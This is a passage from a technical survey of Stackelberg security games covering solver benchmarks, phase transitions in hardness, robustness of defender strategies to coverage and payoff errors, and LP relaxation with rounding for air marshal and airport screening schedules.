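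With that choice of *D*, the answer is by definition yes for half the games at a ratio of 0.5. *A Study of Phase Transitions in Security Games*, by the same researchers, reports shares of 47 to 54 percent at the measured peaks in solving time. The substantive finding is that the share jumps from near 0 to near 1 within a narrow range of ratios, and that the jump is sharper with 100 targets than with 50, and sharper again with 150. The jump does not explain why solving times peak at 0.5. Setting *D* from games with a ratio of 0.3 would move the halfway point to 0.3, but solving times would still peak where they did before. The evidence for 0.5 is therefore the solving times, all of which come from games with random payoffs.

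Adding targets while resources stay fixed makes a game larger and lowers its ratio. With 10 single-target resources, going from 12 targets to 20 lowers the ratio from 0.83 to 0.5, and both changes tend to make the game harder. Going from 20 targets to 100 lowers the ratio to 0.1. The larger size still tends to make the game harder, but the lower ratio now tends to make it easier, so the solving time may rise or fall. A test of size alone has to add resources in proportion to targets.

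Jain and colleagues found that most earlier comparisons used low ratios, where games are comparatively easy. The tests of RUGGED, for example, used ratios of 0.1 and, mostly, 0.2. The 2009 test of ERASER, with 25 resources and 3,000 targets, had a ratio below 0.01. The choice of ratio does not affect ORIGAMI's results in the same way, because its polynomial bound holds at every ratio.

Jain and colleagues also argue that a solver is most useful on the hardest games. With 50 targets and payoffs between −10 and 10, the optimal strategy beat a naive one by 5.07 at a ratio of 0.5 but by only 0.21 at a ratio of 1. The naive strategy spreads *m* resources evenly over the 2*m* targets that attract the attacker most. With 25 resources and 50 targets, it covers every target half the time, regardless of payoffs. A strategy that partly accounted for the payoffs would probably have narrowed the gap.

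### A flat curve and a steep one

A method with no polynomial-time guarantee can look much faster than a method with one. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who repeatedly faces attackers. Each attacker may be one of several types and may strike one or more targets, and the defender knows neither the type nor the number of strikes in advance. The paper's learning algorithm solves a new game in every round, so the solver has to be fast.

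The experiments compared two exact methods. Enumeration solves one linear program for every combination of the attacker types' responses. With up to two strikes, a type's response is an ordered pair of targets. It strikes the first if it can strike only once, and both if it can strike twice. Four targets give 12 ordered pairs per type, so three types give 12³ = 1,728 combinations. The other method puts all the responses into one mixed-integer program, which Gurobi, a commercial solver, solves by branch and bound. The table gives average times over five random games of each size, all with three types and up to two strikes.

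| Targets | LPs to enumerate | Enumeration (seconds) | Mixed-integer program (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,728 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 8,000 | 12.8 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 27,000 | 43.4 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 74,088 | 119 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 175,616 | 282 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 373,248 | 596 | 0.41 |

With three types and two strikes, enumeration time grows as about the sixth power of the number of targets. It grows exponentially only with the number of types and strikes. Each LP took about 1.6 milliseconds in both the smallest and the largest of these games, and at that rate a game with 20 targets would take about a day. The mixed-integer program has 54 yes-or-no variables at nine targets, and its solving time could grow exponentially in the worst case, but in these games it barely increases with the number of targets.

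The flat curve is weak evidence about larger games. The times include both building and solving the program. In the smallest game Chen and colleagues tested, with three targets and two types, the mixed-integer program took 0.24 seconds and enumeration took 0.06. Much of the program's time may be fixed overhead, which would hide growth in solving time across small games. The defender also has one unit of coverage in every game, so the deployment-to-saturation ratio falls from 0.25 with four targets to 0.11 with nine, moving away from the range where Jain and colleagues found the hardest games.

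At nine targets and three types, the mixed-integer program was 1,439 times as fast as enumeration. The ratio is large mainly because enumeration was slow; the program's own time barely changed. Enumeration solves every LP, and a version that first computed upper bounds and skipped LPs that could not contain the best answer, as ASPEN does, would have been a stronger baseline. The two methods agreed on the optimal value to about one part in a million in all 50 paired runs, which supports the program's correctness.

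### Realistic games and random ones

Researchers rely on random payoffs partly because security agencies keep the values they assign to real targets secret. *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025) instead builds test games from public data. In one group of games, rangers patrol a grid from three bases to protect elephants from poachers. The targets come from 3,183 positions recorded by GPS collars on six elephants in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. In the other group, police patrol from five stations to protect hospitals, schools, power equipment and similar sites in Manhattan's Chinatown. A site's value combines a weight for its type with the number of people living nearby. In the general-sum versions, the attacker also prefers targets close to an escape route.

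Krever and colleagues proved that random general-sum games tend to be unrealistically favourable to the defender. Suppose there are 100 targets and one resource. A covered strike gives both players 0. An uncovered strike gives the attacker a random gain between 0 and 1 and the defender a separate random loss between 0 and 1. One resource can make roughly the 14 most attractive targets equally attractive. The attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, so he strikes the one where the defender loses least, for an average loss of about 0.07. In a real city, the sites an attacker most wants to hit are often the ones the defender most fears losing, so a target with so small a loss is much harder to find.

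Krever and colleagues took one Chinatown game with three patrols and schedules of several targets, and compared its realistic version with three kinds of random game. They listed every assignment and solved one LP for each target the attacker might strike.

| Version of the game | Solving time (seconds) | Assignments in the defender's mixture | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 838 | 14 | −0.408 |
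| Random numbers throughout the payoff table | 541.5 | 1.7 | −0.026 |
| Real schedules, random target values | 116.2 | 1 | −0.013 |
| Random schedules and target values | 1.57 | 1 | −0.032 |

Changing only the target values cut the solving time by a factor of seven. In two of the random versions, the defender did not need to randomise. There was no similar difference in the elephant game, where the realistic version took 0.46 seconds and the random ones took between 0.35 and 0.52. Solving times also vary widely among realistic Chinatown games. Five games with three patrols each took between 114 and 2,857 seconds, depending on how long the patrols lasted and how long a patrol had to stay at a target to protect it. The sevenfold difference comes from one game, solved by a method that lists every assignment, and might not be the same with ASPEN.

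Krever and colleagues ran double oracle and three versions of regret matching on zero-sum games. In regret matching, each player repeatedly shifts towards strategies that would have done better. All four algorithms converged faster on realistic games than on random ones. Equilibria of the realistic elephant games also needed only about 40 to 70 percent as many strategies as those of their random counterparts. Random payoffs can therefore make a solver look too fast or too slow, depending on the kind of game.

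A realistic game may be large because it has many possible patrols, even if it has few targets. In one set of elephant games with 10 targets and a single ranger, lengthening the patrol from seven time steps to eight raised the number of possible paths from 9,075 to 41,479 and the total solving time for the experiment from 13.6 seconds to 741. A plot of solving time against the number of targets would not show this growth. Describing each patrol by the targets it protects instead of its exact path can greatly reduce the growth. In a version with two rangers who had to return to base, the same extra step raised the number of assignments only from 841 to 1,024, and the time from 2.1 seconds to 2.7.

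GUARD's games are approximations of real security problems. Krever and colleagues chose the weights for different kinds of site by hand, giving a hospital 1.5 and a utility pole 0.85. Some settings leave a target that no patrol can reach in time, so the attacker strikes there. The ready-made games have at most 23 targets. With 11 or more time steps, the number of patrol paths can exceed a million, which makes the payoff table too large for most computers. GUARD's games are therefore better for testing a solver on realistic payoffs and patrol routes than on thousands of targets.

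## How a small error in coverage becomes a loss for the defender

Defenders rarely achieve exactly the coverage they want. An approximate method may stop short of the optimum, a patrol may get stuck in traffic, and even an exact solver rounds its numbers. The defender's loss from such an error depends mainly on whether the game is zero-sum.

### Zero-sum games

Suppose coverage falls short by at most *d* at every target, and the defender's payoffs at any one target differ by at most *R* depending on whether it is covered. The defender's expected payoff at a target is the average of those two payoffs, weighted by coverage, so the shortfall lowers it by at most *d* × *R*. In a zero-sum game, the attacker strikes the target where the defender's expected payoff is lowest. That lowest payoff can't fall by more than the largest drop at any target, so the defender loses at most *d* × *R*.

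In the zero-sum version of the five-terminal game, the defender loses 4 wherever the attacker strikes, and *R* is 10. If the dog teams guard terminal 1 only 59 percent of the time instead of 60, the attacker strikes there and the defender loses 4.1. The loss is still 4.1 if coverage falls one percentage point short at all five terminals, because the attacker strikes only one of them. A method that computes every coverage probability to within 0.001 would add at most 0.01 to the defender's loss.

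### General-sum games

Suppose the defender has one resource to protect two targets, A and B. The attacker gets 1 from striking an uncovered target and 0 from striking a covered one. The defender loses 10 if the attacker strikes A when it is uncovered, 1 if the attacker strikes B when it is uncovered, and nothing if the target is covered.

The defender would rather the attacker strike B, and wants as much coverage there as possible. But the attacker strikes whichever target has less coverage, and so strikes B only if it has at most half of the resource. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE), the defender covers both targets equally and the attacker breaks the tie in favor of B.

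| Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Attacker strikes | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | B | −0.60 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | B | −0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | B (tie) | −0.50 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | A | −5.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | A | −6.00 |

If A's coverage falls to 0.49, the defender loses 4.6, although *d* × *R* is only 0.1. The other 4.5 is the difference between the defender's payoffs at the two targets when both have coverage of 0.5. This part does not shrink with the error, so the defender still gets −5.01 when A's coverage is 0.499. If A's coverage is 0.51 instead, the defender loses only 0.01.

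The five-terminal game has the same weakness. If terminal 5 has coverage of 0.19 instead of 0.2, the attacker attacks it instead of terminal 4, and the defender's payoff drops from −2.2 to −4.67. This drop is about 22 times the estimate *d* × *R*.

Because ties are normal at an SSE, optimal strategies tend to lie on such an edge. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call an SSE unstable if the attacker has another best response that is worse for the defender. They proved that in games with random payoffs, the defender's optimal strategy is, with probability 1, either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. In zero-sum games, every SSE is stable.

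They also proved that the defender's loss from a switch is rarely negligible. If the defender's payoffs are uniform between −*W* and *W*, the probability that the optimal strategy is mixed and the defender loses at most *g* from a switch is at most proportional to *g*/*W*. These theorems do not cover security games, because they assume an independent payoff for every combination of assignment and target. In a security game, the payoff depends only on the target and whether a resource covers it. But security games have the same kind of ties, as seen in the attack sets that ORIGAMI builds.

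### Safety margins

The simplest remedy is to move a little coverage from the target the defender wants attacked to the others. Covering A at 0.51 provides a safety margin of this kind, which protects against a drop of less than 0.02 in A's coverage as long as B's stays at 0.49.

The margin also has to allow for the attacker's errors. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies players who must estimate the other side's odds from a limited number of observations. It finds that the optimal mixed strategy is usually not robust to even a little of this uncertainty, except in games where the payoff does not jump, such as zero-sum games.

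Suppose the attacker watches the two targets for 101 days and then strikes the one that had the resource less often. With equal coverage, the attacker strikes A half the time, however long they watch. The table shows the results for larger margins.

| Coverage of A | Chance that the attacker strikes A | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | −2.75 |
| 0.51 | 42% | −2.4 |
| 0.60 | 2% | −0.7 |
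| 0.91 | almost 0 | −0.9 |

A margin that is large enough against a perfectly informed attacker helps little here. In the last row, the defender plans for the worst case and loses the same amount, about 0.91, whichever target is attacked. This plan is safe against any attacker, but the defender loses more than necessary.

Some games with schedules, such as Guo and colleagues' example, leave no room for a margin.

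### Robust Stackelberg equilibrium

In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) build the margin into the definition of the equilibrium. They assume that the attacker considers every target whose expected payoff is less than δ below the best available, and picks whichever of these hurts the defender most. A δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium (δ-RSE) is a defender strategy that does best under this assumption, together with the attacker's choice. They proved that one exists in every game for any positive δ, whereas a weak Stackelberg equilibrium does not always exist.

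In the two-target game with δ = 0.02, the defender wants A to be worth at least 0.02 less to the attacker than B. Coverage of 0.51 on A and 0.49 on B achieves this, so it is the robust strategy.

The guarantee depends on the inducibility gap, Δ, which is the largest number such that, for every target, some defender strategy makes that target at least Δ better for the attacker than any other. Gan and colleagues scale both players' payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and prove that if δ is smaller than Δ, the robust strategy gives the defender at most δ/Δ less than the SSE value.

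To create a safety margin, the proof has the defender play the SSE strategy with probability 1 − δ/Δ and, with probability δ/Δ, a strategy that makes the preferred target better for the attacker than the others by Δ. Every other target is then worth at least δ less to the attacker. In the two-target game, Δ is 1 because always covering A makes B better by 1. The defender covers the targets equally 98 percent of the time and guards only A the rest of the time, so coverage is again 0.51 on A and 0.49 on B. The bound on the loss is 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1, or 0.2 in the original payoffs, and the actual loss is 0.01.

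With such a margin, losses in general-sum games are again proportional to the error. If each coverage is off by at most *d* and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, any target the attacker strikes is worth at most 2*d* less to the attacker than the best target under the planned coverage. A defender who plans with δ slightly above 2*d* loses at most about 2*d*/Δ + *d* compared with the SSE value. This bound can still be large if Δ is small. If δ is larger than Δ, the guarantee no longer holds, and the defender's payoff can drop suddenly as δ grows.

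A defender can't rely on the SSE strategy against an attacker with this much leeway. Gan and colleagues constructed a game in which the SSE strategy falls at least a quarter of the payoff scale short of the robust strategy against such an attacker, as does the strategy that assumes the attacker could strike anywhere.

Finding the best robust strategy is much harder than finding an SSE. Gan and colleagues' exact algorithm considers every set of responses that might be nearly optimal for the attacker, and the number of sets doubles with each extra response. They proved that even coming within 1/(2*n*) of the best value is NP-hard, where *n* is the number of responses. Their approximation algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, which is between polynomial and exponential. With 100 responses and an allowed error of 0.1, the bound on its running time is the number of the defender's pure strategies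 to the power 265. The mixture in the proof takes only polynomial time to compute from the payoff table, but finding the best margin is hard.

The hardness proof uses general payoff tables, and the basic security game is much easier to solve. An algorithm can fix a payoff *u* for the defender to secure and a target for the attacker to like best. These determine how much coverage that target needs, and therefore the attacker's best payoff, *v*. Every other target needs enough coverage to limit the attacker's payoff there to *v*. An attack on it must also either give the attacker at most *v* − δ or give the defender at least *u*. If the total coverage needed is no more than the number of resources, the defender can secure *u*. Repeating this for every target and adjusting *u* finds the best value of *u* to any desired precision in polynomial time.

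### Measuring the loss without the optimum

All these calculations compare a strategy with a known optimum. When a game is too large to solve exactly, researchers usually rely instead on tests on small games, upper bounds, or comparisons with another method.

*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests methods on small games in which a defender places sensors on network links to catch intruders on their way to valuable targets. The defender has limits on cost, server load and false alarms. In one version, the attacker sees exactly where the sensors are. One method, RADAR, starts with too many sensors, removes some until the placement obeys the limits, and then tries local improvements. The greedy method adds one sensor at a time. The table covers 3,500 cases on networks of four to eight junctions, small enough to try every placement.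 The normalised defender gap is the optimal payoff minus the method's payoff, divided by the range of payoffs the defender could get.

| Method | Found the optimum | Mean gap | Largest gap | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 19.0 |
| RADAR | 47.3% | 3.6% | 48.4% | 0.33 |
| RADAR without the local improvements | 23.1% | 8.7% | 75.5% | 0.19 |
| Greedy | 14.4% | 42.9% | 78.0% | 0.03 |

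These are true losses, but only for small games, so extrapolating from them would be risky. On the random networks, RADAR's mean gap fell from 7.1 percent with six junctions to 3.8 percent with eight, but the largest single gap occurred with eight. The mean is also a poor guide to the loss in any one network.

Dividing a loss by the payoff range can make it look smaller. In the two-target game, the loss of 4.6 is 46 percent of the range, but it is more than nine times what the defender expected to lose.

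In another version, the attacker knows only the odds, and Lin and colleagues use a second algorithm, RGR, which considers only some of the sensor placements and routes. They report the defender's payoff in the full game's SSE minus the payoff in the smaller game's SSE, again divided by the range. The average size of this difference was 0.43 percent and the maximum was 4.3 percent. The difference can understate the defender's loss, because the smaller game may leave out the attacker's best route and so overstate what the defender would get. A stricter test would evaluate RGR's recommended strategy against the attacker's best response among all routes.

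They also measured a route response gap, which is how much less the attacker gets from the best route the algorithm found than from the best route that exists. A smaller gap did not always mean a smaller error in the defender's payoff. On the four-junction networks the gap was essentially zero, but the defender's payoff still differed by 2.1 percent on average. On the eight-junction networks the payoffs matched exactly, even though the algorithm sometimes missed the best route.

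For larger networks, Lin and colleagues could check only whether a player would gain by switching to another strategy the algorithm had already generated. In the Stackelberg games on ten-junction random networks, the average gain was about 0.0001. They point out that this does not show the answer is close to the optimum, because the algorithm may have missed a better strategy.

An upper bound on the defender's optimal utility limits how far a strategy can be from optimal, even when the optimum is unknown. The optimum of a relaxed problem, which drops some of the constraints, is one such bound. If a strategy guarantees the defender −3.1 and the relaxed optimum is −3, the strategy is at most 0.1 below the true optimum. Researchers often judge rounded solutions this way. The double oracle algorithm gives a similar guarantee when it stops early.

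A large gap between the relaxed value and a strategy's value, however, does not prove that the strategy is poor. In the game with five flights in a ring, the relaxed problem covers every flight and gives the defender 1, but the best real strategy gets −0.2, so an optimal strategy would appear to lose 1.2. In general-sum games, the measured loss also depends on how researchers evaluate the strategy. If they assume that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, the equal coverage in the two-target game appears to have no loss.

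Some games are so large that researchers can compare a heuristic only with another heuristic. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) models drones that defend a city against other drones, on street maps with up to about 277,000 points. Its algorithm, S2D2, divides the city into neighbourhoods, approximately solves a game between one defending drone and one attacking drone in each, and then decides how often to send a drone to each neighbourhood. The paper compares S2D2 with a baseline that sends drones to neighbourhoods in proportion to the value of their best targets and has each drone head for the nearest threatened target.

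The defender's expected loss under the baseline was on average 2.84 times the loss under S2D2 in 80 cities with random target values, and 1.34 times in six cities where security experts had assigned the values. S2D2 took about 15 times as long as the baseline, and 3.5 hours for the largest city.

These ratios show that S2D2 usually beats the baseline, but not how close it is to the optimum. If the baseline loses 284 and S2D2 loses 100, the optimal defence could lose 99 or 10. Mutzari and colleagues also tested both defences against the attack that S2D2 computes, which approximates the attacker's best response. A better attack might do more damage to either defence.

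The proven error bound for S2D2 applies only to cities that divide neatly into separate neighbourhoods. With the 32 neighbourhoods used in most of the experiments, one condition requires a single defending drone to reduce what an attacking drone can destroy in a neighbourhood by more than 99.8 percent. The bound is also for an approximate SSE, in which the attacker may accept slightly less than the best payoff and does so in the defender's favour. By that standard, covering A at 0.49 and B at 0.51 is a good strategy for the two-target game, because the attacker is assumed to strike B, giving up only 0.02, and the defender gets −0.49. A real attacker would strike A, and the defender would get −5.1.

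### Errors in the payoffs

Even an exact solver works from estimated payoffs. In a zero-sum game, if no estimate is off by more than *e*, a strategy that is optimal for the estimates loses at most 2*e* compared with the optimal strategy for the real game. If the estimates are off by 5 percent of *R*, the loss can reach a tenth of *R*, the same as the bound for a coverage error of 0.1. With payoffs this uncertain, computing the coverage to three decimal places makes little difference.

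In general-sum games, errors in the payoffs, like errors in coverage, can make the attacker switch targets. Suppose the attacker's payoff for an uncovered strike on terminal 5 is 5.05, but the defender has estimated it as 5. The table compares three strategies for the five-terminal game. The strategy with a margin takes 0.04 of coverage from terminal 4 and adds 0.01 to each of the other terminals.

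| Strategy | Defender expects if the estimate is right | Defender expects if it is 1 percent too low |
|---|---|---|
| Exact SSE | −2.2 | −4.6 |
| SSE with a margin | −2.36 | −2.36 |
| All assignments equally likely | −5.6 | −5.6 |

The exact solution is the best of the three only if the estimate is right. The margin lowers the defender's payoff by 0.16. With the margin, terminal 4 is worth 0.84 × 6 − 0.16 × 4 = 4.4 to the attacker, and no other terminal is worth more than 3.95. The attacker therefore still chooses terminal 4 even if any one of the attacker's uncovered payoffs is off by 8 percent.

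The direction of the error also matters. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) shows that two estimates of the attacker's payoffs can be equally accurate and still lead to very different results for the defender. In the two-target game, where both targets are really worth 1 to the attacker, a defender who estimates 1.02 for A and 0.98 for B covers A at 0.51 and loses almost nothing. If the errors are reversed, the defender covers A at 0.49 and gets −5.1.

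Gan and colleagues show that if every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, the defender can allow for the errors by finding the robust strategy for the estimated game with δ increased by 2ε. This strategy secures the defender at least V − 2ε, where V is the value of the robust strategy for the true game with δ increased by 4ε. The loss is proportional to ε as long as the total leeway stays below Δ.

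There is also no jump if the attacker's behaviour changes smoothly, as in models where the attacker is more likely to choose better targets but does not always choose the best one. For these models, the survey *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) reports that if the defender learns the attacker's payoffs to within ε, the prediction of the defender's own payoff is off by at most 8ε.

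In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) measured how much an exact SSE can lose against such an attacker. Their defender places decoys in a network of 16 devices with real software vulnerabilities. When the payoffs were based on one version of a standard severity score, the defender's payoff under the SSE should have been −76.92 and was about −77.4. With an older version, it should have been −63.09 and was about −80. Both solutions were exact, and the losses arose because the attacker spread the strikes over all the tied targets. In the second game, the defender's payoffs at these targets ranged from −63.1 to −91.7.

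Planning for an attacker who makes mistakes avoided most of this loss. Against the attacker it was designed for, that strategy's value was 0.4 to 2.4 points below the SSE's theoretical value. It did better than the SSE strategy in all 144 tests in which the defender might have misjudged how often the attacker makes mistakes. It did 0.12 to 0.24 points worse than the SSE strategy against attackers who usually or always struck the target that the SSE assumes.

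Better models of the attacker can also make the game harder to solve. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, studies players who care about risk as well as average payoffs. He identifies conditions under which the attacker always has a single best response, and proves that even then it is NP-hard to find a solution within some fixed distance of the optimum.

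## Solving a relaxed problem and rounding the answer

When an exact solver is too slow, a defender can solve an easier problem and then repair the answer. A small linear program (LP) finds assignment probabilities that obey every rule on average. A random draw turns them into one assignment, and a repair step removes whatever breaks a rule. Each step takes polynomial time, even when the schedules make the exact problem NP-hard. This faster method gives less protection, because the probabilities may not match any real mixed strategy and the repair takes marshals off flights.

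### The relaxed program

For the air marshals, the program has one variable for each pairing of a marshal with a schedule, the probability that this marshal flies it. It maximises a number *z* under three sets of constraints:

- each marshal's probabilities add up to no more than 1;
- for each flight, the probabilities of every marshal on every schedule that includes it add up to no more than 1;
- *z* is at most the defender's expected payoff from a strike on any flight.

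The sum in the second constraint is the flight's coverage, which is limited to 1 because no flight may carry two marshals. One LP is enough because the game is zero-sum. With 10 marshals and 1,000 schedules, the LP has about 10,000 variables, while the number of assignments can exceed 10²³.

Every real mixed strategy satisfies these constraints, so the program's value is never below the true optimum. But the program does not require the probabilities to be an average of actual assignments, so its answer, called a marginal solution, can be badly wrong.

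Suppose there are three flights and two marshals, and the schedules are flights 1 and 2, flights 2 and 3, and flights 1 and 3. The defender loses 6 if the attacker strikes an uncovered flight and nothing if the flight is covered. The program can assign each schedule a probability of 0.5. Each flight is on two schedules, so its coverage adds up to 1 and the expected loss is 0.

But any two of these schedules share a flight, so only one marshal can fly at a time. One marshal covers two flights, so the coverage probabilities of the three flights add up to at most 2. The best real strategy picks a schedule at random, which covers each flight two-thirds of the time and loses 2.

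Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling-up Stackelberg Security Games Applications using Approximations*, give a condition that guarantees every marginal solution is a mixture of real assignments. It comes from work by Budish and colleagues on random allocation. The probabilities are put in a table with a row for each marshal and a column for each schedule, so that each rule limits the total of some set of cells. The condition holds if the rules can be split into two groups so that, within each group, any two sets of cells are either nested or have no cells in common.

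The basic game passes the test, with the rows as one group and the columns as the other. The three-flight game fails it. The rule for flight 1 covers the first and third columns, the rule for flight 2 the first and second, and the rule for flight 3 the second and third. Each pair of rules overlaps without nesting, so each rule would need its own group, and the test allows only two.

### Repairing the air marshals' schedule

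Sinha and colleagues start from the marginal solution and use comb sampling to draw at most one schedule for each marshal, with the probabilities given by that solution. On average, every flight gets the coverage in the marginal solution, but on a given day two marshals may be assigned to the same flight.

The repair starts with the most overcrowded flights and cancels schedules until no flight has more than one marshal. When possible, it cancels a schedule whose flights are all overcrowded, because this leaves no flight uncovered. Otherwise, it cancels one of the clashing schedules at random. Cancelling a schedule never breaks another rule, so the repair always ends with a valid assignment.

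In the three-flight game, suppose the marginal solution has marshal A take flights 1 and 2 half the time and flights 2 and 3 the other half, while marshal B takes flights 1 and 3 half the time and otherwise stays home.

| Marshal A draws | Marshal B draws | Probability | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | home | 1/4 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 and 3 | home | 1/4 | 2 and 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1/4 | either, with equal probability |
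| 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 1/4 | either, with equal probability |

The coverage is 5/8 for flights 1 and 3 and 3/4 for flight 2. The attacker strikes flight 1 or 3, and the defender loses 2.25. This is only 0.25 worse than the optimum, but it is 2.25 worse than the value of the relaxed program.

### Repairing a passenger-screening plan

Sinha and colleagues apply the same method to airport screening. Brown, Sinha and colleagues developed the model with the US Transportation Security Administration in *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2016). The screener sorts passengers into categories by flight and risk level and sends each passenger to a team of equipment, such as an X-ray machine and a metal detector. Some teams catch more attackers than others, each type of equipment can screen only a limited number of people an hour, and everyone must be screened. The attacker chooses a flight but not a risk level.

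The table entries are now numbers of passengers. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, X-ray machines can handle 7 people and metal detectors 15. The arrows show how each number changes as the method samples and then repairs.

| Team | Category 1 (2 people) | Category 2 (5 people) | Category 3 (10 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.5 → 0 | 1.5 → 2 | 0.5 → 1 → 0 |
| X-ray and metal detector | 1.5 → 2 | 3 | 0 |
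| Metal detector only | 0 | 0.5 → 0 | 9.5 → 9 → 10 |

Comb sampling rounds each column so that it still adds up to the right number of people, but it sends 8 people to the X-ray machines. The repair moves one person in category 3 from the X-ray machines to a metal detector, which brings the metal detectors to their limit of 15.

The repair chose category 3 because it is the largest. Moving one passenger out of ten changes the chance of detection less than moving one out of two, and the riskiest categories tend to be small. When passengers still need a team, the repair serves the smallest categories first and prefers equipment already close to its limit, assuming that the most effective equipment is in the greatest demand. When Sinha and colleagues instead took passengers from the smallest categories first, the defender's payoff at 110 flights was almost 35 percent worse.

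Unlike the air marshals' repair, this one can fail, leaving some passengers whom no team can take. That was rare in the experiments, and drawing a new sample takes only milliseconds.

Brown and colleagues' solver, MGA, changes the constraints before it solves the LP. Where two capacity limits overlap, it splits one into two smaller whole-number limits, until the constraints pass the test for marginal solutions. The answer is then always a strategy the defender can carry out. However, the best strategy may need a split that is not a whole number, so MGA finds the optimum only under certain conditions.

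### What the guarantees are worth

An algorithm is *r*-approximate if its strategy is always worth at least 1/*r* of the optimum. For the air marshals, Sinha and colleagues prove *r* = 2^*C* × *k*, where *k* is the number of marshals and *C* is the largest number of other flights that share a schedule with any one flight. The factor *k* accounts for clashes on the flight itself, and 2^*C* accounts for repairs to the flights that share a schedule with it, each of which might remove the first flight's marshal.

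In the three-flight game, *C* and *k* are both 2, so the guarantee is an eighth of the relaxed coverage, and the method achieves at least five-eighths. In larger games the guarantee is too weak to use. With 700 flights, 10 marshals and 1,000 schedules of five flights, an average flight shares schedules with about 28 others, and the guarantee is billions of times smaller than the relaxed coverage.

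The proof also bounds coverage, and the bound carries over to payoffs only if no payoff is negative. In the three-flight game the optimum is −2, so a strategy worth half the optimum would be worth −1, which is impossible because it is higher than the optimum. Every payoff in the experiments was negative, so the bound does not carry over to them.

The guarantee for screening is a factor of *c* if the repair succeeds and keeps the chance of detection in every category to at least 1/*c* of its relaxed value. This assumes most of what the guarantee concludes. The assumption is plausible for large categories, where rounding 4.5 people up to 5 changes little, whereas rounding a marshal's 0.5 up to 1 doubles the value.

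### Why no polynomial method can promise much more

Xu's equivalence between solving a game and finding the defender's best response applies to exact solutions. Sinha and colleagues extended it to approximate ones by proving that a game is at least as hard to approximate as its best-response problem. They then proved that both applications are hard to approximate, even when the game is zero-sum. Their 2017 preprint ruled out any logarithmic factor unless P = NP. The 2018 version ruled out any factor of *n*^(1 − ε), for every ε above 0, a far stronger result.

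Both proofs start from the independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a network such that no two are linked. No polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it within a factor of *n*^(1 − ε) for a network of *n* points, for any ε > 0, unless P = NP.

For screening, each point becomes a team, and each link becomes a machine that both its teams need. The machine can handle only one passenger, so two linked teams can never both work. One more team, which has plenty of capacity but never catches anyone, takes the remaining passengers. The number of passengers who get a useful check is then the size of an independent set, and the chance of detection is proportional to that number. A mixed strategy is an average of assignments, so at least one of its assignments does as well as the average. A good approximate strategy would therefore contain a large independent set.

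In the air marshal problem, each point becomes a schedule with two valuable flights of its own. Each link becomes a flight shared by the schedules of the two points it connects, and since no flight may carry two marshals, only one of those schedules can be flown. The attacker has no interest in these shared flights. Each valuable flight also has a second schedule that contains only that flight.

This makes 2*n* valuable flights, and the defender gets 2*n* − *k* marshals. To cover them all, *k* marshals must cover two each, which requires an independent set of size *k*. A valuable flight is worth *k* to the defender if it is covered and *k* − 2*n* if not. If no assignment in the mixture uses more than *j* of the two-flight schedules, the strategy is worth at most *j*. A strategy worth a tenth of the optimum would therefore contain an independent set at least a tenth the size of the largest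 one. Nobody knows the size of the largest set in advance, so the proof involves running the algorithm for every possible number of marshals.

The air-marshal result depends on the choice of zero point for the payoffs. In these games, a simple strategy that uses only single-flight schedules covers every valuable flight with probability 1 − *k*/(2*n*), which is at least a half, but has a value of 0. Adding 2*n* to every payoff would not change either player's choices, but the simple strategy would then be worth 2*n* and the optimum 2*n* + *k*, at most 50 percent more. The screening result is harder to dismiss, because its payoff is proportional to the chance of catching the attacker.

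### The experiments

Sinha and colleagues tested their method on random zero-sum games, with 30 games of each size. The defender's payoff was −1 for a strike on a protected target and between −2 and −10 for a strike on an unprotected one. The air-marshal games all had 10 marshals and 1,000 schedules of five flights each. The screening games had six risk levels, eight types of equipment and 20 kinds of team.

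| | Air marshals | Passenger screening |
|---|---|---|
| Rival method | column generation | MGA |
| Where the rival met its 60-minute limit | 700 flights | beyond 110 flights |
| Time for rounding at that size | a few seconds | about 10 seconds |
| Average loss compared with the rival | 19% at 300 flights, 5% at 900 | at most 1.49% |
| Largest game for rounding | 3,500 flights, under 5 seconds | 280 flights, under 25 seconds |
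| Loss at the largest size | not measured | not measured |

The problem sizes are realistic. About 3,500 international flights left the United States each day, and 220 flights an hour could leave Atlanta, the busiest case for screening. The company that ran the air marshals' software told Sinha and colleagues that the software treated the game as zero-sum and used column generation, which took hours and was stopped before it finished.

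They expected the loss at 3,500 flights to be well below 5 percent because it had fallen as the number of flights grew, but column generation could not solve games that large for comparison. They could have compared the strategy's value with that of the relaxed program, which their method computes anyway, but they report only the running time.

The comparison at 900 flights is uncertain. Column generation had already reached its time limit at 700 flights, and if it also stopped early at 900, its strategy may have been worse than the optimum and the true loss larger than 5 percent. Sampling causes an error in the other direction. Rounding was evaluated by averaging 1,000 sampled assignments, and the attacker strikes whichever flight happened to get too little coverage in the sample, which makes the rounded strategy look slightly worse than it is.

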